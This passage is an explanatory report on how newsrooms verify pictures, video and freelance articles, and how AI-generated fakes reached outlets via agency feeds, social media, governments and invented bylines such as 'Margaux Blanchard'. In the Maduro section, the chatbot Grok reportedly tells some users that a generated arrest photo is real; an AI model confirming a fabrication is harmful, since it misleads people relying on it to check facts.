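# How newsrooms verify images, video and text in the age of synthetic media

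## What newsroom verification is and what synthetic media changed

Verification is the work a news organisation does before publication to establish where an item came from, whether anyone altered it, and whether it shows what its sender claims. The item can be a photograph, a video, a recording, a quotation or a whole article. Since about 2022, AI systems have produced convincing pictures, voices and prose on request, and established news organisations have published some of that output as real. Journalists and researchers use the term "synthetic media" for images, video, audio or text that an AI system made or altered, wholly or in part. Whether a newsroom catches such material depends on who handles an item before it reaches the reader and what each person checks.

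### A picture's route to the page

News outlets get many of their pictures from photo agencies, which collect images from photographers and other agencies and license them to clients. Paul Melcher, who held executive posts at the agencies Corbis and Gamma, describes the usual route on his site Kaptur. For a photograph of smoke over a bombed street, for example, the photographer picks the frame, writes a caption and files both to an editor at the agency's local bureau. That editor sends the picture to the global picture desk, where another editor releases it to clients. A partner agency abroad may pick it up under contract, and someone on its desk releases it to customers in that country. A picture editor at a newspaper then chooses it from the hundreds on offer, and a copy editor, who reads the page last, sees it in place above its caption. Any of these six people could stop the picture.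 Sometimes no professional starts the process, because the picture comes from a passer-by's social media account (known in the trade as eyewitness material) or from a government press office.

Six people offer less protection than it might seem, because agencies receive too many pictures to examine each one. According to Kaptur, the Dutch news agency ANP takes in around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, or more than forty a minute. Agencies therefore vet a supplier once, on admission, and afterwards treat whatever it sends as checked. Kaptur estimates that this chain of trust holds for about 99.9% of images, but gives no count to support the figure. At that rate, it would still fail for sixty pictures a day at ANP alone. The system also fails for all of a supplier's pictures if that supplier becomes unreliable. In 2026, manipulated and AI-generated war pictures from the Iranian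 agency SalamPix reached several German newsrooms this way. Once a picture has been distributed, the agency can only send a kill notice, an instruction to clients to stop using an item and remove it from their systems.

### An article's route to the page

Text is checked by different people. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two systems. Under the magazine model, a fact-checker who had no part in the reporting checks the story line by line against the writer's source material and sometimes interviews the sources again. Under the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for the facts, editors question anything that looks doubtful, and the copy desk may check spellings, figures and places. Among the outlets surveyed, 34% gave the job to designated checkers and 15% to copy editors. The rest left it to some mix of the journalists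 and editors who had produced the story. These figures cover only science journalism and are eight years old, and stories were already going through fewer layers of checking then. George Johnson, a science writer with more than 35 years' experience, compared the older process to a series of nets and said that "it's collapsed to one or two nets."

In May 2025 the American technology magazine Wired published a feature, which it later retracted, about couples who marry in online worlds such as Minecraft. Nobody has traced a real person behind the byline, "Margaux Blanchard", and several of the people quoted do not appear to exist. *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, by the trade journalist Charlotte Tobitt, draws on the magazine's own account. An editor liked the pitch, and the author answered notes "promptly and amicably" during the edit, so nothing looked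 wrong at either stage. Wired generally requires a fact-checker and a more senior editor to read a first-time contributor's piece, but this one went out without a proper fact-check or the senior edit. Days after publication, the author could not supply the details that the payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque.

That made an editor suspicious. The editor ran the text through two detectors, programs that estimate from the content itself whether an item is synthetic, and both rated it as probably human. Settling the matter took a closer reading, more correspondence with the author and research by the head of the research desk. The check that Blanchard failed was an accounting one, and it came after publication.

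Tobitt also reports that an editor at another magazine had stopped Blanchard much earlier, with almost no effort. The editor asked for a reporting plan, got generalities back, and rejected the idea, giving a hypothetical example of what would have worked. Blanchard then promised to interview the hypothetical example.

### What a checker asks

First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists who use online material, reduces verification to five questions: whether the item is the original or a copy, who made it, when, where, and why.

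The question about the original comes first because the others depend on it. If a picture circulated years ago and a checker is looking at a fresh upload, the date and place the checker finds may be wrong too. "Who made it" also needs care, since the person who posts a video is often not the person who filmed it. In First Draft's example, an eyewitness in Cairo sends a clip to a friend in Paris, who puts it online, and the checker needs to find the eyewitness. Similarly, the timestamp on a post shows when the video was uploaded, not when it was filmed. Before any of this, the guide recommends asking whether the event happened, a check so basic that people skip it. Someone with a video of angry queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport would first look for reports of trouble there.

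Picture desks also ask whether anyone altered the file and whether it shows what the caption says. Whether a file counts as altered depends partly on whose rules apply. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024) explains that the Associated Press (AP) forbids even the removal of red-eye, while Getty Images permits it, according to The Conversation. A picture can therefore break an agency's rules and still fairly show what was in front of the camera. An unaltered picture can also have a false caption. Desks can't always answer these questions. First Draft describes the work as collecting clues until they corroborate one another, and warns that sometimes they never do.

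People often use "verification" and "fact-checking" interchangeably. Craig Silverman's *Verification and Fact Checking* traces the fact-checker's job to New York in the 1920s, when the founders of TIME wanted staff to confirm or refute every checkable statement that reporters had gathered. Magazines that still do this form of verification call it fact-checking. The term acquired its more familiar meaning with FactCheck.org, which started in 2003, and PolitiFact, which followed in 2007. Their staff judge whether claims that politicians have already made in public are true. Political fact-checkers publish their findings about other people's statements, whereas verification takes place before a newsroom publishes material under its own name, so readers may never learn of the errors it catches.

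### Faked news pictures before AI

Editors dealt with doctored photographs long before anyone could generate one from a written prompt. On 31 March 2003, the Los Angeles Times published a front-page photograph of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. The newspaper's *Editor's Note* acknowledged that its staff photographer Brian Walski had merged two frames, taken moments apart, to improve the composition, and that several civilians in the background appeared twice.

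The picture had also gone to sister papers. At the Hartford Courant, Thom McGuire, the editor in charge of photography, went through about 500 pictures that Sunday night. He liked Walski's so much that he rang Los Angeles for more caption information, but he did not verify the image itself before running it across six columns. According to Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, a Courant employee noticed the repetition while looking through images for a friend, and McGuire asked for an investigation after examining the picture at roughly 600% magnification. The Los Angeles Times fired Walski on 1 April.

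In August 2006, Reuters distributed a photograph of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Adnan Hajj, who had freelanced for the agency since 1993, had edited it with Photoshop's clone tool, which copies one part of a picture onto another, and this made the smoke look thicker. He said he was removing dust marks. After bloggers spotted the alteration, Reuters found that a second picture, of an Israeli F-16, showed three flares when the plane had dropped only one. The agency withdrew all 920 of his photographs, as Press Gazette reported in *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006).

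*Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007), published by the British photographers' group EPUK, reports that during the war Reuters had let its photographers bypass the Beirut desk and file straight to the global picture desk, so that pictures would move faster. This removed one of the people who might have stopped the picture. In its own account Reuters (2007) blamed human error, but it also dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East and reserved sensitive images for senior photo editors.

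In July 2008 Sepah News, the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, released a photograph of four missiles rising together. Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed it, and the Los Angeles Times, the Financial Times and the Chicago Tribune put it on their front pages, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. An American political blog, Little Green Footballs, called it a fake the same day. The New York Times' *In an Iranian Image, a Missile Too Many* (2008) marked two large areas that closely matched other parts of the frame. Only three missiles had launched. A day later Sepah News replaced the picture with one that showed the fourth still on the ground, and AFP retracted the original. The Associated Press (AP) had not used the four-missile version on the first day, according to its report on 6abc.

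The Princess of Wales case of March 2024 was milder but more awkward for the agencies. Kensington Palace posted a family photograph on a Sunday morning to mark Mother's Day, and the agencies distributed it. People on social media soon noticed inconsistencies, such as a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan. AP, AFP, Getty and Reuters withdrew the picture that evening. *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that PA Media, the main British agency, asked the palace for clarification, got none, and withdrew the picture on Monday. AP never suggested that the scene was invented, and the princess apologised for what she described as an amateur's experiment with editing. AFP's news director, Phil Chetwynd, admitted on BBC radio that AFP should not have validated the photograph, and said that the palace was no longer a trusted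 source (*Kate Middleton photo fallout*, Good Morning America, 2024). He added that AFP's previous withdrawals had involved the North Korean and Iranian news agencies (*Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP*, Mediaite).

Professional picture editors approved all four images, and people who had no part in that decision flagged them. They could spot the changes by eye because the editing had left visible traces, such as duplicated civilians or repeated puffs of smoke. Each altered picture was also made from at least one real photograph, so someone could, in principle, compare the altered version with an original.

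### What generative AI changed, and what it left alone

A wholly generated picture has no original to compare it with. Its maker also needs far less than Walski and Hajj, who had to be in a war zone with a camera. GIJN's *Building Trust and Authenticity in Visual Journalism in the Age of Deepfakes* covers a 2024 panel where Alessia Glaviano of Vogue Italia pointed out that a person can now make an image on a living-room couch and claim to be reporting from Gaza. Arthur Grimonpont of Reporters Without Borders told the same panel that generators had gone from childlike drawings to high-definition video in two years, and that telling authentic from synthetic had become "totally impossible". He overstated the difficulty, since forensic analysts were still identifying generated news pictures in 2026, but less so for an editor with a deadline and no forensic training.

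In text the bigger change is volume. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid describes "a blizzard" of AI-written pitches. Another editor told Tobitt about a 3,000-word article full of things that could not be true. When the editor pointed them out, a second draft arrived in about three hours. A hoaxer once had to put in days of work for each attempt, but can now try enough editors to get a story accepted even if most of them reject it.

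The hoaxer can also invent reporters and interviewees. Editors have long taken a quick, courteous and well-informed reply as a sign that they are dealing with a real reporter, but a chatbot can easily produce such replies. Press Gazette's *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* found that most of Blanchard's published stories relied on named people whose details its reporters could not verify online.

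Plenty of deception needs no AI. For example, anyone can post real footage of an old war with today's date. Even a perfect AI detector would miss this because the footage isn't synthetic. Checkers expose it with a reverse image search, uploading a frame to a search engine and looking for earlier copies. Staged scenes are another old problem. Critics of the 2006 Lebanon coverage alleged that photographers had used children's toys and religious texts as props in the rubble, and EPUK observed that Reuters' new measures did little to answer them.

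People who work on verification disagree about where the effort should go. Trainers and many editors trust staff who ask the questions above in a fixed order about every item, however it was made. Developers of detectors reply that no staff can examine 60,000 pictures a day, so software has to do the first sorting. Supporters of content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, want cameras and editing programs to establish what is genuine so that editors don't have to hunt for fakes. Some critics of the industry focus instead on speed and cost. They argue that a newsroom that drops a desk to save minutes, or runs a stranger's article without a fact-check, will keep publishing fakes until it gives its staff time to look.

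## How AI-generated images and video got into the news

Whether better training, software or signed files would have stopped a particular fake depends a good deal on how it reached the newsroom. A picture with an agency credit is assumed to have been checked already, while a TikTok clip comes with just a username. Governments and the outlets close to them send out material in which they have a stake. A few of the most awkward cases began with a genuine photograph that someone had tried to improve with AI software. Between August 2025 and October 2026, fakes reached national broadcasters, news agencies and large newspapers by several of these routes.

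### Through an agency feed

In the largest known case, the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which distributed them to ANP in the Netherlands and to three German picture services, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. RTL Nieuws, the Dutch broadcaster RTL's news service, took three of the pictures from ANP, and the magazine Der Spiegel got its copies from the German services. *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann's 2026 report for Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle (DW), describes this route. DW had used SalamPix pictures too.

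SalamPix was already an accepted supplier, as Kaptur points out, and so was Abaca, so Abaca and Picture Alliance passed the pictures on without inspecting each one. Newsrooms trusted the agencies in turn, as German law generally lets them do. A newsroom can receive even more images a day than an agency does. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026, compared with ANP's 60,000. But nobody had hidden where the pictures came from. Der Spiegel credited its picture of an Iranian aircraft carrier to SalamPix, Abaca Press and Picture Alliance, in that order, so an editor who read the credit could see an Iranian supplier and two resellers.

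The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports Der Spiegel's finding that an Iranian photographer admitted to feeding pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling their source. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work.

Belga, the Belgian news agency, told ANP that it had doubts about the pictures. ANP examined their metadata (the date, device and software details stored in a file), ran forensic checks and found several signs that they were fake. In early March 2026 the Dutch press reported that ANP had removed about 1,000 pictures. ANP also warned RTL Nieuws, which took down the three it had used and published an explanation identifying them. Der Spiegel then found that it had used SalamPix material, and named at least nine other German outlets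 that had done the same, including Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the public broadcasters WDR and Deutschlandfunk. Outsiders had spotted the doctored pictures from Beirut in 2006 and Iran in 2008, but this time people in the news industry found the fakes, some of which had been available for about two months by then.

Der Spiegel sent five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German image forensics company. Neuramancer classed three as probably AI-generated: the aircraft carrier seen from the air, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. The company found nothing suspicious in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls.

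DW's fact-checkers enlarged a street scene from February that supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike on Tehran. The lettering on a wall and a car was not in any language, the walls of one building bulged, and a car and a bus in the corner did not match any existing model. Another picture, captioned as security forces opening fire on demonstrators on 8 January, showed a gunman with two different shoes and part of his right hand missing.

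They also went back through older SalamPix pictures. One purported to show protesters clashing with the regime's forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022, when image generators had been open to the public for only a few months. Several people in it have deformed fingers, some of which look wooden, and a face at the right edge is distorted. The fake is crude by the standards of 2026, but it had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

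The figure of 1,000 reflects ANP's decision to cut off a supplier, and ANP did not establish that every picture from that supplier was false. DW and The Decoder together describe fewer than a dozen individual fakes, and Neuramancer cleared one of the five pictures that Der Spiegel had thought suspicious enough to test. BVPA's *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), a position paper from the German picture agencies' trade association, describes the manipulated pictures that arrived through international distribution as isolated cases. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but the published evidence doesn't contradict it.

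The photographer's admission may not explain everything either. The Revolutionary Guards would like foreign readers to see pictures of an aircraft carrier, but not of security forces shooting at demonstrators. Pictures of the crackdown were scarce, dangerous to take and in demand abroad, so whoever made the one of the shooting may have just wanted something to sell.

One of the German services, ddp, had already dealt with a fake picture two months earlier. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and fake pictures of his arrest appeared within minutes. One showed him handcuffed in a bloody shirt. Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review*, a digest of other outlets' reports, says that ddp received it from a partner agency, Polaris, without an AI label. The Berliner Morgenpost, a Funke group newspaper,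 published it with the credit "ddp/WD/Polaris".

AFP's analysts flagged the picture after the verification tool InVID WeVerify gave an 84% likelihood that it was AI-generated. They also found visible faults: a soldier had no little finger, and the blood on the shirt had barely touched the undershirt. The newspaper deleted the picture and apologised, and ddp withdrew it. By 9 January, Polaris had still not explained where the picture came from. In March, ddp was again among the distributors, this time of SalamPix.

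*Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, mentioned the same missing finger and bloody shirt. It also said that no credible outlet had published the picture, and treated this as evidence against it. That is a reasonable clue, but it was wrong here if this was the Polaris picture, as the description suggests. Once an agency has distributed a fake, other people's trust in that agency can be mistaken for evidence that the picture is real.

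A news agency can also publish a fake it found on social media. On 4 October 2025, the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) reported that activists from an intercepted aid flotilla were leaving Israel. It illustrated the story with a picture of ships flying Palestinian flags, credited to Facebook. In *Photo of Flotilla in STA News Report Was Fake*, Drugovič (2025) used a reverse image search and found that a Facebook user had posted the picture on 1 September, more than a month earlier. Borut Batagelj, who researches AI at the University of Ljubljana, pointed out that the flags were nearly identical, one flag was not attached to a pole, and the lettering on the ships was distorted. STA removed the picture when the fact-checkers sent their questions, and its editor-in-chief said publishing it was a mistake.

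### From social media

The fake that started the run of Maduro pictures was better made. Ian Weber, an AI video enthusiast in Spain with fewer than 80 followers on X, gave Google's image generator a one-line prompt asking for Maduro held by American assault troops. He also asked for a grainy photograph, which made the result look like a hurried snapshot. The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026), an AFP interview with Weber, reports that he cropped off the generator's visible watermark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement of the raid. He said he wanted to see whether such a small account could make a picture spread.

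The picture spread almost at once, and prominent accounts presented it as the first photograph of Maduro in custody. Users who asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether it was real were sometimes told that it was. Two days later, Weber commented under his post that he had made the picture with AI, but hardly anyone saw the comment. Others made their own versions, which, according to Detesia, a German detection company quoted by Euronews (2026), were cruder and included soldiers with three hands and a Maduro covered in blood.

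Cropping the picture removed its visible logo but not SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools embed in the picture itself and Google's software can detect. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) lists Google's detector among its sources, accessed on 3 January, the day of the raid. Spotlight is the fact-checking network of Europe's public broadcasters. PolitiFact found uncropped copies of the picture and got the same result. It credits Tal Hagin, an analyst who works from publicly available material, with tracing the image to Weber. Editors soon had a simpler test, because the agents escorting Maduro in the genuine photographs do not wear combat fatigues.

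Lakić (2026), in *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*, found that several news sites in the Balkans had already published Weber's picture on 3 January. It also appeared in articles from the following days, when debunks were easy to find. Some sites published it with a warning that it was unconfirmed.

Lakić also describes how The New York Times avoided publishing suspect images of Maduro. One picture in circulation showed him in white clothes that resembled pyjamas, apparently in a military aircraft. The newspaper asked its specialists in AI and disinformation to look at the supposed first images, and one of them noticed that the cabin had two rows of windows, one above the other. The Times kept the pictures out of its coverage and explained why on 4 January. The flaw was visible to the naked eye, and the newspaper had someone whose job was to look for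 it, even on a deadline during one of the biggest stories of the year.

Fakes of Maduro kept turning up in the news after fact-checkers had debunked them. In March 2026 at least six Taiwanese outlets, including the Liberty Times, FTV and Yahoo! News Taiwan, reported that he was having a breakdown in his Brooklyn jail, and illustrated the story with what looked like security camera footage of his cell. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, found SynthID watermarks in the outlets' copies of the image, even though one had been heavily reprocessed. Its report, *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026), notes that a Colombian fact-checking site had exposed the image in January, so the outlets could have found the answer online without analysing the image themselves.

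A magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Afghanistan on 31 August 2025 killed more than 800 people, mostly in the mountains of Kunar province. MailOnline, the Daily Express, the Mirror and The Sun all published two pictures of collapsed buildings under a moonlit sky, one of which also showed small fires and groups of people standing about. The Times used one of the two. *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that a Google image search labelled both pictures as made with Google AI. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that they carried Google's SynthID watermark and thought they were most likely entirely AI-generated. Full Fact cautioned that the watermark shows only that someone used Google's AI on a picture, so parts of these two could be real.

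Four of the newspapers gave the source of the pictures as X, the social media platform, which suggests that nobody had identified a photographer. MailOnline later said the pictures came from "an established Afghan news website". The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted them within hours of the earthquake, but Full Fact could not find out where Shamshad got them. Editors seem to have relied on an established outlet close to the event having published the pictures, instead of finding out who took them. The earthquake was real and the location was plausible, which would have given a hurried editor more reasons to go ahead. The British outlets removed the pictures when Full Fact contacted them, but one still headed the Daily Express's live coverage when Full Fact published its findings on 12 September, twelve days after the earthquake.

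AI-generated videos can show invented people as well as invented scenes. On 31 October 2025, during a US government shutdown that threatened SNAP food-stamp payments, Fox News Digital published a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". It quoted several TikTok videos. In one, a mother told taxpayers it was their job to feed her children, and in another, a woman talked about her seven children by seven fathers. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that the videos were AI-generated. By the end of the weekend, Fox had rewritten the story under a new headline saying that AI videos of SNAP recipients had gone viral, and had added an editor's note.

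The original story carried the byline of a freelance production assistant. It also mentioned that a Fox contributor, Brett Cooper, had discussed one of the women on YouTube and called the video "insane", so the clip had already fooled, or at least interested, someone better known. The story treated the videos as testimony. If a reporter had asked either woman for her name, the county that paid her benefits and ten minutes on the phone, any answer would have been informative. Reporters who expect to interview the people in a story do this routinely, but it is easy to skip when a video already supplies the quotation.

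On Sunday 15 February 2026, ZDF, one of Germany's two national public broadcasters, aired an AI-generated clip with a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The clip, which showed officers pulling a mother away from her children, was part of a report on children's fear of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, on ZDF's main evening news magazine, "heute journal". The presenter, Dunja Hayali, had introduced the report by saying that many videos of ICE operations were circulating and that not all were real. heise online (*ZDF*) listed other signs that the scene was synthetic, including a made-up official crest and a generic uniform. A second clip was genuine but unrelated to ICE, and showed police in Florida in 2022 leading away a teenager who had threatened a school shooting.

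An earlier version of the report had gone out on the Friday without either clip. According to ZDF's account in heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*, the New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, adapted the piece for the Sunday programme and added two scenes from the internet. The programme's editors approved the new version, and ZDF conceded that they should have noticed the AI footage. ZDF did not say which editors had approved it, or why a finished report needed changing. The fake footage came in with late changes to a report whose original material was sound and had passed one programme's checks, so an editor might reasonably have thought of the report as already checked.

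ZDF took two days to call this a mistake. On Monday it blamed a technical error, saying the clip should have carried a label, which was lost when the report was transferred. A spokesperson added that the report showed how both real and AI-generated images create fear, although the report had not discussed fakes. On Tuesday the editors apologised and withdrew the piece, and on Friday ZDF recalled Albrecht. If Monday's account was right, somebody at ZDF knew the clip was synthetic and the failure was in the labelling. The later account leaves it unclear whether the clip had fooled anybody or someone had used it as an illustration without much thought. *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images*, an AFP report in The Local, adds that ZDF had also carried a fake picture of Maduro the month before.

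### From governments and outlets close to them

Newsrooms have long treated official handouts as a special case, because the sender is known and the motive is obvious. AI has made it easier to doctor the images in them. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed US radar equipment at a base in Qatar before and after it was completely destroyed. Taipei Times (2026) reported that, according to researchers, someone had used AI to add the damage to a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain from the previous year. Because the original image was public, anyone who found it could compare the two. Hagin, who had traced the Maduro picture to Weber, also exposed this one.

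Staff at the Tehran Times may have known the material was fake when they published it. The SalamPix case shows how the same kind of material spreads further. A foreign editor would be suspicious of a picture from the Revolutionary Guards, whose media arm got a doctored photo of a missile launch onto Western front pages in 2008. The editor doesn't have that reason for suspicion when the picture arrives under a French agency's name.

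Allied governments pose the problem too. In September 2026 Trump posted a picture of the Chinese president's red-carpet arrival in Washington. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* reports that the picture appeared to have been altered with AI. AFP could compare it with a picture of the same moment by its own photographer, Brendan Smialowski, which showed Trump grimacing as a bomber flew overhead. Editors had less evidence to check against in January, when Trump posted a picture of a blindfolded man and said it was Maduro aboard a US warship. A newsroom can check an official picture most easily if its own photographer was present, but officials tend to release pictures from places where the newsroom had no photographer.

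### Real pictures made better, and a fake used as proof

Some of the AI-altered images that misled newsrooms began as real photographs. MS NOW, the American news channel formerly called MSNBC, broadcast and published a portrait of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Someone had enhanced the portrait with AI, which made him look more handsome than he was. The OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti*, a short AI-written entry in its incident database, says the channel did not know about the change and later issued a quiet correction.

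The usual questions would not have helped much, because Pretti was a real person, the portrait was recognisably of him, and nobody had put a false caption on it. An editor would have had to compare it with another photograph of him to notice that the face had changed. The harm is also harder to name than in the other cases, since the picture didn't show an invented event. But the shooting was highly contentious politically, and the flattering portrait gave critics of Pretti's supporters a valid complaint.

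Enhancement can also change how large an event appears. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March 2026, social media users shared a picture of an enormous blaze. The picture had Google's watermark. Digital Journal, which carried AFP's report, says the original shows the same scene with a far smaller fire. Confirming that there had been a fire near the airport would not have exposed the exaggeration. Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that enhancement can alter faces, textures and lighting, and that the result may look more real than the original. Enhancement can also make a crowd look bigger or a protest more violent.

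In October 2026 the American news site Axios wrongly reported that a genuine clip had been doctored. The clip, which went viral on 15 October, showed an upside-down American flag behind Nafisa Fai, a candidate for office in Washington County, Oregon, as she gave a speech in Somali at an event in Minnesota. Axios offered as proof pictures in which the flag hung the right way up. *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026) reports that a recording of the broadcast event showed the flag upside down, as in the clip, and that the pictures Axios had used as evidence were false.

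Slager's piece is an opinion column that accuses Axios of partisan motives, but the error can be explained without them. He writes that Axios got the pictures from another newsroom, the Oregon Journalism Project, which got them from Fai's campaign, though he adds that this last point was later disputed. The Project announced a retraction of its own story on 20 October, and Axios withdrew its report. Axios had compared a doubtful item with a second picture, as checkers are supposed to do, but it had not asked where the second picture came from. A full recording of the speech existed and would have settled the matter.

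### Hard to see, or never looked at

Many of these fakes could have been caught without forensic tools. ZDF's clip had the name of an AI video generator on it. The Tehran street scene, when enlarged, showed writing in no known alphabet, and the soldier in the Polaris picture had only four fingers. In Ljubljana and Taipei, an image search or a quick check for earlier reports should have been enough. The ability of staff to recognise a fake was hardly relevant in such cases, because there is little sign that anybody opened the file and examined it.

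Other images had far fewer visible clues. Full Fact named no visible flaw in the earthquake pictures, and the evidence against them is Google's watermark and Farid's analysis of it. Weber's picture showed the wrong uniforms, but an editor could not have known that until the genuine photographs appeared. The Pretti portrait and the Erbil fire are even harder to spot, because most of what they show is true. Telling staff to look more carefully at such pictures would not have helped much, because they needed a detection tool, an original image or a photographer they could ring.

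Even obvious fakes are easy to miss in routine picture editing. DW's checkers noticed the gunman's odd shoes after they had learned that the supplier was suspect, and they had time to examine the whole frame. A picture editor sees the same photograph at a small size among hundreds of others, credited to a well-known agency, and has no particular reason to study the gunman's feet.

The volume of pictures is a better excuse for agencies than for their customers, though. Nobody can inspect 140,000 images a day, but DW publishes far fewer than that, and RTL Nieuws used only three from SalamPix. A desk could enlarge only the pictures it had already chosen, and could narrow the checks further by concentrating on war pictures from suppliers it did not know. This would still take minutes on every story, when the desk has the least time to spare, and it would not have helped with the earthquake pictures.

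The known cases are also a poor sample because they include only the fakes that somebody caught, and an image with an obvious error, such as a flag floating in mid-air, is more likely to be caught than a clean forgery. Google's watermark helped to expose Weber's picture, the earthquake pictures, the jail cell and the Erbil fire, all made or altered with Google's tools. A forger who used software without such a mark would have left checkers less evidence. The Mahabad picture had wooden fingers, yet more than three years passed before anyone looked at it again. Picture archives probably hold better fakes than that one, so carelessness may account for a smaller share of all the fakes newsrooms have published than of those they know about.

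## How invented authors, experts and quotations got into print

Editors usually check an article much more closely than a picture. A busy picture desk may barely glance at an agency photograph, but someone at almost every publication reads a freelance feature from start to finish and sends the writer questions. Editors mostly learn from this whether the piece is clear and suits the magazine. An invented quotation looks the same on the page as a real one, so somebody has to contact the interviewee to find out whether the interview took place, and many outlets leave that to the writer.

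Editors also tend to trust the writer. The American site Antiwar.com accepts articles from anyone who meets its standards, according to Anzalone and Garris (2026) in *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site*. Those standards include word count, which a chatbot can easily meet.

Even before chatbots, news outlets published writers who may not have existed. In 2018 the White House claimed that the nuclear deal with Iran had allowed the country to increase its military budget. When Washington Post reporters asked for a source, officials sent them a Forbes article by Heshmat Alavi. The Intercept's *An Iranian Activist Wrote Dozens of Articles for Right-Wing Outlets* (2019) reports a defector's allegation that the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had made Alavi up. If the defector was right, people still had to write dozens of articles themselves to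 maintain the persona.

### Margaux Blanchard

Wired retracted Margaux Blanchard's feature soon after publishing it in May 2025, but Business Insider, SFGate, Cone Magazine and others still had Blanchard's articles online three months later. They removed the articles only after Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch from Blanchard and alerted Press Gazette.

TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* counted six American and British publications that had run the byline. One was Index on Censorship, a free-expression nonprofit. SFGate published a feature about Disneyland influencers. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, ran an article on children's mental health services that cited experts the site later could not trace.

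Wired's managers later said the pitch had appealed to them because it offered a quirky subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and community. They said you couldn't make a better one "if you built it in a lab". A chatbot asked for a Wired pitch would probably produce something like this. Wired skipped the fact-check, which would have tested the story's facts rather than its appeal, because a fact-checker would have tried to reach the couples.

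An editor who gave his name only as Mike had done a simpler check. He asked Blanchard for samples of earlier work and received two academic papers with her name on the first page. One had a different surname at the top of its pages, and a search for the titles turned up the real authors. He never replied to her. Tobitt quotes him as saying that he may have been one of the first targets and "might have fallen for it" if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications.

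Business Insider removed two first-person essays by Blanchard, investigated further and took down 38 essays in all, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases. The Washington Post reported that Business Insider had also replaced the author pages of 19 people with editor's notes. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that the company had concerns about "the authors’ identity or veracity", which is weaker than saying that AI wrote all 38 essays or that none of the authors exists. The investigation found no such problem in news articles or videos. Personal essays are an obvious target because the author is often the only source a fact-checker can contact.

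### Earlier bylines as references

In September 2025 The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, asked freelancers for stories about the privatisation of health care. Its executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, liked a pitch about "membership medicine" from a writer called Victoria Goldiee. She said she had written for The Globe and Mail and the Canadian magazines The Walrus and Maisonneuve, and had already interviewed several people for the piece, including Danielle Martin, a Toronto doctor. A search for her name brought up articles in The Guardian, The Cut, Architectural Digest and Dwell, and the magazine's editors agreed to assign the story.

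Hune-Brown then had second thoughts. He wondered why someone in Toronto had published so much in New York and Britain, and why a freelancer would do so many interviews before anyone had agreed to pay for them. He found no trace of Goldiee in the Canadian titles, and Martin had never heard of her. When Hune-Brown asked her for samples, she sent a link to a newsletter from The Walrus that did not carry her name, and The Walrus said she did not write it. He noticed how mechanical the pitch's phrasing was only when he reread it after these checks.

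He then contacted people she had quoted in print. Her Dwell article about the neglected corners of a home quoted ten leading designers and architects. One of the designers and representatives of two others said they had not spoken to Goldiee or had not heard of her. A Pennsylvania State University professor, whom Goldiee had placed in the wrong department, had not spoken to her either. In the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, Goldiee had quoted a lawyer who appears not to exist and a real emeritus professor, Elaine Sutherland, who could not recall speaking to her.

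Hune-Brown arranged a video call, which Goldiee changed to a voice call ten minutes beforehand. She said she lived on "Bloor", one of Toronto's busiest streets, and that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. When Hune-Brown mentioned that he had written to the professor in Scotland, she hung up.

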